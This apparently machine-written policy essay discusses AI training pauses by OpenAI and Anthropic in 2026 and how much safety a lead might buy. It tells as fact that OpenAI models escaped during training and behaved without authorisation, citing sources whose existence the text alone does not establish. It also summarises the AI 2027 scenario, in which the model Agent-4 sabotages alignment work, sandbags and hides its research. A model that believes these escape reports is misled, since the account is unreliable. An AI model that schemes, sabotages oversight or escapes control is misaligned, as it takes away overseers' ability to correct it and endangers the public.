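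OpenAI decided not to restart the training run in which the escape happened and instead planned a new run with more alignment training. While the pause was still in force, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the arrangements since the pause: frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

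OpenAI paused work on its best models for 11 days and resumed it six days after the public announcement. The company had other delays at the same time. On 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", said Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Altman also postponed the company's sale of shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

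OpenAI was level with Anthropic or slightly ahead on public benchmarks, and the two were tied on Epoch AI's index in late October. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. OpenAI kept launching products during the pause, including a personal assistant at its developer conference on 29 September.

OpenAI may have lost less by pausing because it was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that earlier in September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much capacity. A company short of capacity can use at least some of the training chips idled by a pause to serve customers. There is no evidence, though, that OpenAI paused for this reason.

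### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and better protection against theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and related work. The delay didn't affect the models Anthropic was already selling, and its other research continued.

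Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic had acted proactively. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing how much ground Anthropic could lose to competitors by waiting, not claiming that it could wait because it was ahead.

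Anthropic led OpenAI by about 11 weeks in early November, so a six-week loss would use up more than half of its lead. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because a training run that starts in January can use any improvements Anthropic's researchers have made to their methods since November.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate is for dangerous capabilities in general, so Anthropic could still lose more than three days of sales if its next product is delayed for longer.

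Some readers doubted that the delay was real. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would expose a fake delay. Records of the original schedule and of how Anthropic used its chips in December would settle the question. The transfer of more than 100 staff is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

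A third commenter, RogerDearnaley, suggests that Anthropic had room to wait because OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn and Chinese companies were falling behind. If he is right, the delay is an example of a company using its lead for safety. Amodei hasn't given this as his reason, but *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his more general argument that the American advantage over China leaves room for reasonable precautions.

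### Did incidents or leads cause the pauses?

Incidents explain the timing of most of the slowdowns better than leads do:

| Slowdown | Incident shortly before? | Company's position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Yes | Behind or level |
| Anthropic, summer | Yes | Level or ahead |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Yes | Level or slightly ahead |
| Anthropic, November to January | No | About two and a half months ahead |

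OpenAI paused twice without a clear lead, both times soon after one of its models had escaped. Warnings alone had not led it to pause. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company months before the first attacks.

An incident gives a company reasons to pause that are unrelated to its lead. It is evidence that continuing is more dangerous than managers had thought, and in Fudenberg and Koh's race model, a high enough hazard makes pacing an equilibrium even when no firm is ahead. An incident also raises the risk that staff will leave if the company continues. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed without a pause.

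But incidents don't explain all the pauses and delays. Astra's test results gave OpenAI a separate reason to slow down in August, and GPT-6.1 Astra was late because of how it behaved in tests. By mid-August every major AI developer had reported a security incident, according to Axios, yet two weeks later Nolan could name only two that had disclosed training pauses, OpenAI and Anthropic. Other developers may have paused quietly. Stopping may also be easier for the companies with the best models, the most money and the largest safety teams.

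The only slowdown without an incident came from Anthropic, which had a clear lead. This fits the idea that a lead gives a developer room for caution, but it is a single case with several other possible causes. Anthropic had seen its own models misbehave a few months earlier, and Amodei had publicly called for the industry to slow down, so it would have been awkward for his company to do nothing. Politicians were also calling for new restrictions.

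A lead may affect how long a pause lasts more than whether it happens. Freedman said that the length of these efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. Nolan describes both companies as trying to look careful without slowing so much that customers leave for a better model. OpenAI's full stop in September lasted 11 days, while Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks. But Anthropic stopped much less, so the comparison is only weak evidence that its lead gave it more time.

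Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the length of a pause matters less than whether a company takes enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard. By that test, OpenAI's rule that it would resume only with better safeguards was more useful than a fixed two-week pause. But OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's pauses a good first step and asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

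### Calls for everyone to slow down

If all the leading companies slowed down equally, none would lose its place. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios. Anthropic disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, a process called recursive self-improvement.

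In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes how slowly governments react, comparing them to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, AI workers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed it. The statement said that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours.

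Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a slowdown later, with an outside body to support it. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. The outside body was meant to let each company check that the others were really slowing down. That would address a problem from the summer, when outsiders couldn't see Anthropic's halts.

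Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced afterwards. It can't have been the main cause of OpenAI's first pause, which had probably started before the letter was published. The letter may have encouraged both companies to talk about their pauses in public.

The letter also doesn't require its signatories to do anything or set a threshold at which a slowdown should begin, so a company can endorse it and keep training at full speed until someone else builds the tools.

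In September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for a slowdown in AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Altman supported pacing but said it didn't mean stopping. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he proposed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and warned against letting a few organisations control powerful AI. At a staff meeting that month, Altman also raised the possibility of a voluntary pause that OpenAI would coordinate with its rivals. Siddiqui reports that agreement might be hard to reach.

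### Why companies can't simply agree to pause

Even if the companies agreed, the agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A classic example is competitors agreeing to limit what they produce, and a promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to hold back their next models for three months could look very similar.

Defending the agreement on public safety grounds may not work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition is harmful. AI companies could argue that a pause to fix a specific danger is different from a general ban on competing, but they couldn't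 be sure of winning.

The law allows a company to pause on its own, and two companies may pause at the same time if they decide independently. Competitors may also jointly ask the government for new rules, as they did in the July letter. Joint safety standards are usually less legally risky than an agreement about release dates, because a company that meets the standards can release its model whenever it likes.

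A law from Congress requiring every developer to wait would be safest, because developers wouldn't need a private agreement and any company that cheated would face a penalty. Congress could also exempt pacing agreements from antitrust law. This is probably part of what Anthropic meant when it asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

### The White House Accord

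The US government's main response in September was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on the 29th by President Trump, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

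The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu. It also vaguely mentions possible future laws. Trump called it "morally binding".

Outside evaluators could make it easier to tell whether a company is being careful. But the accord doesn't require signatories to wait before training or releasing a model, so a company that slows down loses as much to its rivals as it would without the accord. Because the accord is voluntary, it also can't change antitrust law or give companies legal protection for agreeing on a pause.

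The participants disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu writes that Sacks treated the accord as completing the work. According to Newsroom America, a Newsweek commentary argued that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI.

### Amodei's second essay and OpenAI's reply

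In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", his November essay announcing the pretraining delay, Amodei lists minimum requirements for a federal law. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

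He also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. The rule would apply to every developer, so the leader could obey it without leaving its American rivals unrestricted.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version of the waiting period on its own. Lifland calculates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would cause delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. By his figures, the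 waiting period is a much bigger sacrifice than the six-week delay to pretraining, provided Anthropic keeps to the waiting period.

Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks they don't go nearly far enough. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland expects that making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an international agreement. He also prefers limits on the computing power companies use for AI research to rules that block a model until it is judged safe enough, because he thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputes about that judgment.

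Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that AI companies should stay liable for harm. His main objection is to Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", Amodei's term for adopting good practices that others then copy because they compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pushes others to build superintelligence faster, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it loses something by doing so, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

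OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to agree on these limits and to show that their safeguards are good enough before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

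The weak point of OpenAI's proposal is that its limits would be "evolving". Downes's (2026) commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls that word a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a little harsh, because a developer that couldn't show its safeguards were adequate would have to stop. But a company under pressure from a rival has a strong reason to raise the limit or accept a weaker safeguard. The proposal would remove the competitive disadvantage of slowing down only if someone other than the developers set the limits and enforced them on all developers at once.

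## How much safety a few months might buy

A delay of 11 days or six weeks makes AI safer only if developers learn something useful in that time. Nobody has measured how much safer a month of work makes a model. The existing estimates come from a few forecasters and an economist, and depend on judgments about AI systems that don't exist yet.

### A two-month lead in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which starts three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. By September 2027, its best model, Agent-4, makes a year's worth of ordinary progress in AI algorithms every week. The nearest rival, a Chinese company, is two months behind. At that pace, Agent-4 would make more than eight years of ordinary progress in two months, although its design is close to its limits.

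OpenBrain's safety team suspects that Agent-4 is sabotaging its work. When the team adds random noise to Agent-4, the model gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been holding back. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, but such probes also raise false alarms. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to an older model while it investigates. The chief executive prefers extra safety training and monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

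The AI Futures Project's scenario splits into two endings when a committee of company managers and government officials decides whether to slow down. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, partly because a leak has caused public outrage. In the other, OpenBrain keeps racing because the evidence is speculative, China is close behind, and the people deciding would lose power by slowing down. OpenBrain's later AI systems then use the race to argue for deploying them ever more widely, and eventually kill everyone.

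The lead is two months in both endings, so it can't explain why only one committee slows down.

The slowdown ending also describes what OpenBrain does with the time:

- **October 2027:** OpenBrain stops copies of Agent-4 from sharing memory and brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise. They question isolated copies until their stories contradict each other, and find that Agent-4 has been hiding its research into how AI models work internally. OpenBrain shuts it down and trains Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4.
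- **November:** The US government shuts down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%.
- **December:** The rival has caught up.
- **January 2028:** OpenBrain has Safer-2, a model that is both transparent and aligned.

OpenBrain therefore gets its first aligned model only after its lead has gone. It can take that long because the government has given it five times its rival's computing power. Without that help, two months would have been enough to discover that Agent-4 was dangerous and replace it with a more transparent model, but not to build an aligned one.

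The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, as the more plausible one. It then wrote the slowdown ending by looking for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point, so that ending isn't a forecast that two months would be enough. The project doesn't recommend either ending.

The forecast dates have also moved. In November 2025, the forecasters added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence. Their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. Their next scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments don't act and recommends delaying it to 2040. No company or country has a lead close to ten years, so that plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China.

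### Plans for different levels of political will

In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt published "Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk" on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He put the risk at 75% if AI advances rapidly with almost no safety effort, Gan reports. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, uses the same four letters for a related set of plans:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety | What the time would fund |
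|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US, China and perhaps others, under a verified agreement | About ten years | A slow, managed transition to more capable AI |
| B | The US government, without a strong agreement | A lead of at least a year | Alignment research by the most capable AI that people can still control |
| C | One or more companies that are somewhat concerned | Whatever lead they can build | Alignment work late in the race |
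| D | A handful of employees at a leading company that isn't concerned | None set aside | Whatever those employees can do |

Under Plan C, a company uses its own lead for safety work. With the leads of late 2026, it would be two or three months ahead of its nearest American rival. Plan B needs a lead of at least a year, so the US government would first have to lengthen the American lead by coordinating willing companies and sabotaging projects that refuse to cooperate. Marsh considers Plan B much worse than Plan A because it could lead to war, but better than leaving the decision to companies. At the time of writing, Plans C and D seemed the most likely and Plan A seemed the least likely.

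Plan B also requires a government to create the lead, whereas most arguments about leads and safety treat the lead as given. Creating it may use up some of the time or goodwill that the lead was meant to provide.

### A cap on monthly risk

In August 2026, a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four rules that the US government could impose on every American developer:

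- **A temporary pause** on improving the best models, with all computing power going to customers.
- **Minimum shares of computing power**, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research.
- **A lag on research models**, so that companies could automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A cap on risk**, such as a 1% chance per company per month of causing an existential catastrophe.

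The forecasters favour the last, which they call a safety-case regime, but think it would take the most preparation. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk of each company's planned work over a set period. The government would average their estimates and require each company to stay below a risk cap. A company with strong evidence of safety could keep advancing, while one that had just caught its model plotting would have to stop using it or add safeguards.

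In the proposal's worked example, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to get from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost every intellectual task. There is a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over during this period. In the example, the proposed regime cuts the chance of takeover to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

The forecasters calculate that with three companies, a total risk of 40% corresponds to roughly 1% a month for each. This holds if the takeoff still lasts 18 months, since 1 − 0.99^54 is 42%. But a regime that slows companies down would lengthen the takeoff. Over 30 months, a constant 1% a month from each company would bring the total to 60%, and the cap would have to be below 0.6% a month to keep it at 40%. A monthly cap therefore doesn't limit the total risk unless the government also limits how long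 companies can operate near it.

The forecasters admit that 1% a month is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The forecasters also expect companies to press the assessors for low estimates, and worry that a government could use subjective ratings to punish a company it dislikes. Minimum shares of computing power would be easier to check.

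### How Gan's model turns time into safety

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the figures from this example in a three-part model of the same takeoff period.

**Research speed.** Capability rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. The speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the computing power a company gives to capability research, so four times as much computing doubles the speed. Computing power doubles every six months, and by the end more capable models make research ten times as fast for the same computing. At full speed, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half takes three.

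The stock of safety knowledge, S, grows by 0.086 a month when a company uses 5% of its computing for safety. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing used for safety.

**Monthly hazard.** The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet:

hazard = (danger from models in use + danger from advancing) × e^(−S).

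The first danger continues during a pause because companies are still running their existing models, while the second stops. Gan assumes that the two dangers contribute equally at full speed, and that three quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months.

The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

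Each month of learning multiplies the remaining hazard by e^(−0.086), or about 0.92. Three months multiply it by e^(−0.258), or 0.77, which would lower H from 1.39 to 1.07. A pause at the start of the takeoff also adds about 0.006 to H because existing models run for longer. Overall, a three-month pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 66%.

The same formula gives results for other pauses at the start, if every company pauses and then resumes at full speed. The last column assumes that companies put all their computing into safety during the pause. This makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, although it uses 20 times as much computing:

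| Length of pause | Hazard ahead, 5% of computing on safety | Catastrophe risk, 5% on safety | Catastrophe risk, all computing on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 months | × 0.84 | 69% | 58% |
| 3 months | × 0.77 | 66% | 50% |
| 6 months | × 0.60 | 57% | 29% |
| 12 months | × 0.36 | 40% | 9% |

Gan chose the learning rate to make a year of work cut the risk from 75% to 40%, so the table isn't evidence that it would. Both percentages come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and attached the 40% to its safety-case regime, whereas Gan assigned it to a 12-month pause. The model is useful for working out what follows from these judgments, such as how much three months would reduce the risk if 12 months reduced it that much.

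The results are very sensitive to the learning rate. A 12-month pause leaves a 60% risk if the rate is a quarter lower and a 6% risk if it is twice as high.

The benefit of a pause also depends on the starting risk. Gan also tries a starting risk of 25%, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10% for comparable outcomes. If a pause cuts the hazard in the same proportion, three months would lower a 25% risk to about 20%, a drop of five percentage points instead of nine.

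### When only one company waits

The table assumes that every company pauses, but a company using its own lead to pause does so alone. In Gan's model, each of three companies produces a third of the hazard. If one pauses for three months at the start and the others carry on unchanged, the modelled risk falls from 75% to about 72%. Even if the company puts all its computing into safety during those months, the risk falls only to about 68%. These figures assume that the other companies learn nothing from its research, so publishing the findings could do more for safety than lengthening the pause.

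Gan studies a more lasting kind of restraint, in which companies choose what share of computing to give capability research throughout the takeoff:

| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
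| One company cuts its share to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | Not reported | 57% |

If only one company adopts extreme restraint, risk falls 27% as much as it would if the same rule applied to everyone. If the company instead cuts its research share to 10%, the risk falls only to 68%.

Racing companies go so much faster because each counts only its own third of the hazard, and because delay lowers its chance of winning the commercial prize. At the racing pace, one more month would lower the cumulative hazard by about 0.083. Under a common rule, companies would accept a month's delay for a reduction of just 0.0025, which is enough to make up for receiving their profits later.

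But Gan set the strength of this commercial contest to make companies choose a 50% research share, so the model isn't evidence that real competition is that strong. At that strength, a three-month head start over two evenly matched rivals raises a company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 38%. That is a fairly small commercial advantage to give up by waiting three months, yet in the model it is enough to keep all three companies racing.

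Extra safety spending doesn't remove this pressure. If every company has to spend 25% of its computing on safety, racing companies raise their research share to 75% and the risk falls only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the risk falls to 4%. For the same reason, the White House Accord, which includes audits but doesn't limit speed, doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

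Publishing every capability discovery immediately would slow AI development, because no company could get ahead. Companies would then have no reason to hurry and would slow to the pace set by a common rule. This argument is nearly the opposite of the idea that a lead makes room for safety. It describes an idealised case, though, because real companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who would also read the discoveries.

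The model can't show whether a leader would be more careful than a follower, because all three companies start at the same level, each chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, and none can slow down after seeing that it is ahead.

### When to spend the time

A company with a three-month lead can probably use it only once, so it has to decide when. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most useful late in the takeoff, when the risks of going too fast are greater and smarter AI can help with alignment. It objects to fixed shares of computing power mainly because they add most of their time when AI is less capable.

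The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* takes a similar view of Plan C, accepting some risk of losing control of AI at earlier stages to save more time for making the eventual handover to AI safe. Different timing might make sense if the company had a large lead or if methods of controlling AI failed sooner.

Under Gan's baseline formulas, by contrast, pausing early works better. A three-month pause at the start cuts the risk to 66%, while one at the halfway point of the capability scale cuts it only to about 72%. By then, the models in use are much more dangerous, so the pause itself adds a good deal of hazard. It also comes too late for the extra knowledge to prevent some of the danger.

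This result depends on safety research being equally productive throughout. The later pause would do as much good if research during it were about twice as productive as at the start. That seems plausible if AI can do much of the work by then, so the formulas don't refute the case for waiting.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason to start with safety. A company's computing power quadruples during a year of waiting, so a company that starts the takeoff a year late can keep to the original pace with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use much of the rest for safety without falling further behind.

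That paper examines whether a government could promise both a hazard close to 1% a month and a delay of no more than 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times too high, so developers would have to halve it almost six times. If they put all their computing into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them about 17 months. The whole takeoff may last only 30 months, and developers also need computing to build the final model. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the fitted figure, the government couldn't keep both promises under any rule.

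At the fitted productivity, the policy of this kind with the smallest loss starts with 7.5 months of safety work, and customers would also lose 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years. If the government wanted the guarantee to hold even with much less productive research, customers would lose 13% of the value over five years and all of it in the first two. Few companies would voluntarily stop serving customers for two years, however large their lead.

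### What makes extra months useful

The learning rate in Gan's model represents all the factors that determine whether extra time improves safety. If it were zero, slowing down would only expose people to existing models for longer.

How much safety a few months add depends partly on whether safety researchers need the newest models. Gan assumes that everything they learn from weak models protects equally well against stronger ones. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some faults appear only in stronger models. If so, an early pause adds less safety than the table suggests. In the scenario *AI 2027*, researchers could find out what Agent-4 was hiding only by questioning Agent-4. But a developer has to train a dangerous model before studying it.

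How much safety a few months might buy also depends on how much of the work AI can do. According to Gan, Amodei argues that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan adds that this doesn't give regulators a number they can rely on. In *AI 2027*, AI systems do most of the intellectual work on Safer-2. The AI Futures Project says that hundreds of top human researchers would have needed many years to do that work alone.

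If Safer-1 sped up safety research as much as AI research in general, three months with it would be worth five years of unaided work. Agent-4 could in theory do more than three times as much, but it was sabotaging the research. A developer can rely only on work that it can check or that comes from a model it trusts. There is also reason to doubt that AI can do the hardest parts of safety research yet, because when models designed evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful.

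Time also helps more when researchers know what to look for. OpenBrain's team made progress within a month because it had a suspect, several specific warning signs and a way to test them. In Gan's model, knowledge grows steadily, as though researchers always had a useful next experiment, but progress in real testing is less regular. Apollo Research expected to need a long time to develop its experiments on Claude Opus 4.6, so one extra week would probably have achieved little, while two months might have produced a proper assessment.

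Some safety measures need little extra time. A developer that catches its model trying to corrupt its successor can stop using the model that day. It can also pay for more monitoring, or choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk to a simple slowdown partly because a cap would reward such measures even when a company takes them without slowing down.

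## When the rival is China

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek reported a training cost of $6 million for V3, the model R1 was built on. Within days DeepSeek's app topped Apple's App Store, as NBC DFW (2025) reported, and shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%. Many people concluded that America's lead in AI had disappeared.

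### What R1 showed about the gap

R1 came out four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which suggests a gap of about that length. The following week, Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that the gap was longer. He thought V3 was more informative than R1, and that it performed close to American models seven to ten months older.

Both figures can be right. R1 added reinforcement learning to V3, and in early 2025 every developer still spent little on that stage, so several companies could make large gains cheaply. Amodei expected this to end as spending rose. A new training method can therefore bring followers closer for a while. A country that plans to use a seven-month lead for safety may have only four months.

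Amodei also thought the low cost was normal. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. V3 came out as much as a year after the American models he compared it with, and he put it about a factor of two behind them, so a cost eight times lower (4 × 2) would be on trend. DeepSeek also reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, which Amodei guessed was a third to a half of what a major American developer had. He runs a competitor and had reason to play down R1, but CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap for a later DeepSeek model is consistent with his.

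OpenAI responded by bringing forward some releases. Amodei called for stricter export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips to China. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, but his government first tightened chip controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 it restricted sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that Amodei had wanted banned. In July it agreed to allow those sales again, and in December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200.

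### What a foreign government changes

If OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, Anthropic loses customers, but Amodei fears much worse if China overtakes the United States. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagines a state that controls millions of AI systems smarter than any human expert. Such a state could run swarms of autonomous drones, watch its whole population, and perhaps weaken nuclear deterrence by finding other countries' submarines. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) reports that China's military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles, and argues that a new ability could go from the laboratory to the field in weeks.

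In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, fears like these count as enmity. But the follower's enmity limits the leader's caution, so Beijing's fear of an American victory matters more here than Washington's fear of a Chinese one. Amodei gave Beijing some reason for fear in a 2025 essay, where he hoped that export controls would produce a "unipolar world" in which the United States and its allies might take a lasting lead in everything, including military power.

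Checking what a foreign rival is doing is also harder. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Congress could require the same of every American developer. Chinese developers would admit such evaluators only if Beijing agreed. Anthropic itself says that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The chips and data centres also have ordinary uses. A country that secretly continues while others pause could take the lead. Anthropic adds that the inspection systems for earlier arms treaties took decades to build.

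If inspectors found cheating, no court or regulator could punish it in both countries. An American company that broke an American pacing law could face fines or a court order, but a government that broke an agreement would face only what other governments chose to do, such as cut off trade or resume AI development at full speed.

A follower can erase a lead through theft, without doing any research. According to Anthropic, Chinese developers create thousands of fake accounts to distil American models. Stealing a model's parameters would be worse, because the thief would have the whole model. If a developer with poor security pauses, thieves have more time to steal its work while its models aren't advancing. Security that can withstand a major state could also take far longer to build than the lead lasts.

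Governments can also keep a trailing developer in the race. A private company that falls far behind may run out of money and give up, but a government can keep funding it for as long as it thinks the technology matters. Anthropic says the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. The US government helps American developers in other ways, including government contracts and chip controls that hold back their Chinese competitors. Goldstein cites a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations.

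### Amodei's buffer argument

In January 2026, Amodei set out how export controls could make AI safer:

1. Democracies can't slow down much on their own, because authoritarian countries would keep going.
2. Powerful AI needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and China is several years behind in making them.
3. Refusing to sell China chips and chip-making equipment would therefore slow it down for a few years.
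4. This would give democracies a "buffer" that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully and still win comfortably.
5. Laws and industry standards could then manage the race between companies within democracies.

Amodei made the same case that month at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where he appeared with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said he couldn't slow down to Hassabis's longer timeline because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. SmarterX reported him saying that without chip sales to China, it would become "a question of competition between me and Demis", which he was confident the two could work out.

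In his September essay, as Bauschard (2026) summarises it in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also says he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

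The lead over China in the autumn of 2026 was probably six or seven months, which was too short for that. In its May paper, Anthropic set a goal of a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028. It thought the United States could reach it by closing gaps in the chip controls, stopping distillation and promoting American AI abroad.

How much time the controls would create depends on how much they slow China down. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months of normal American progress behind:

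| Chinese pace, compared with normal American pace | Time China needs to match today's American models | Gap after a year if American companies don't slow down |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | 7 months |
| 75% | 9 months | 10 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 13 months |

If controls halved China's pace, American companies could stop for 14 months before China caught up. They could instead work at half speed without losing any of their lead for as long as the controls held. Slowing China down could therefore help safety more than the size of the lead suggests. The halving is an invented figure, though, and nobody has measured how much the controls slow China.

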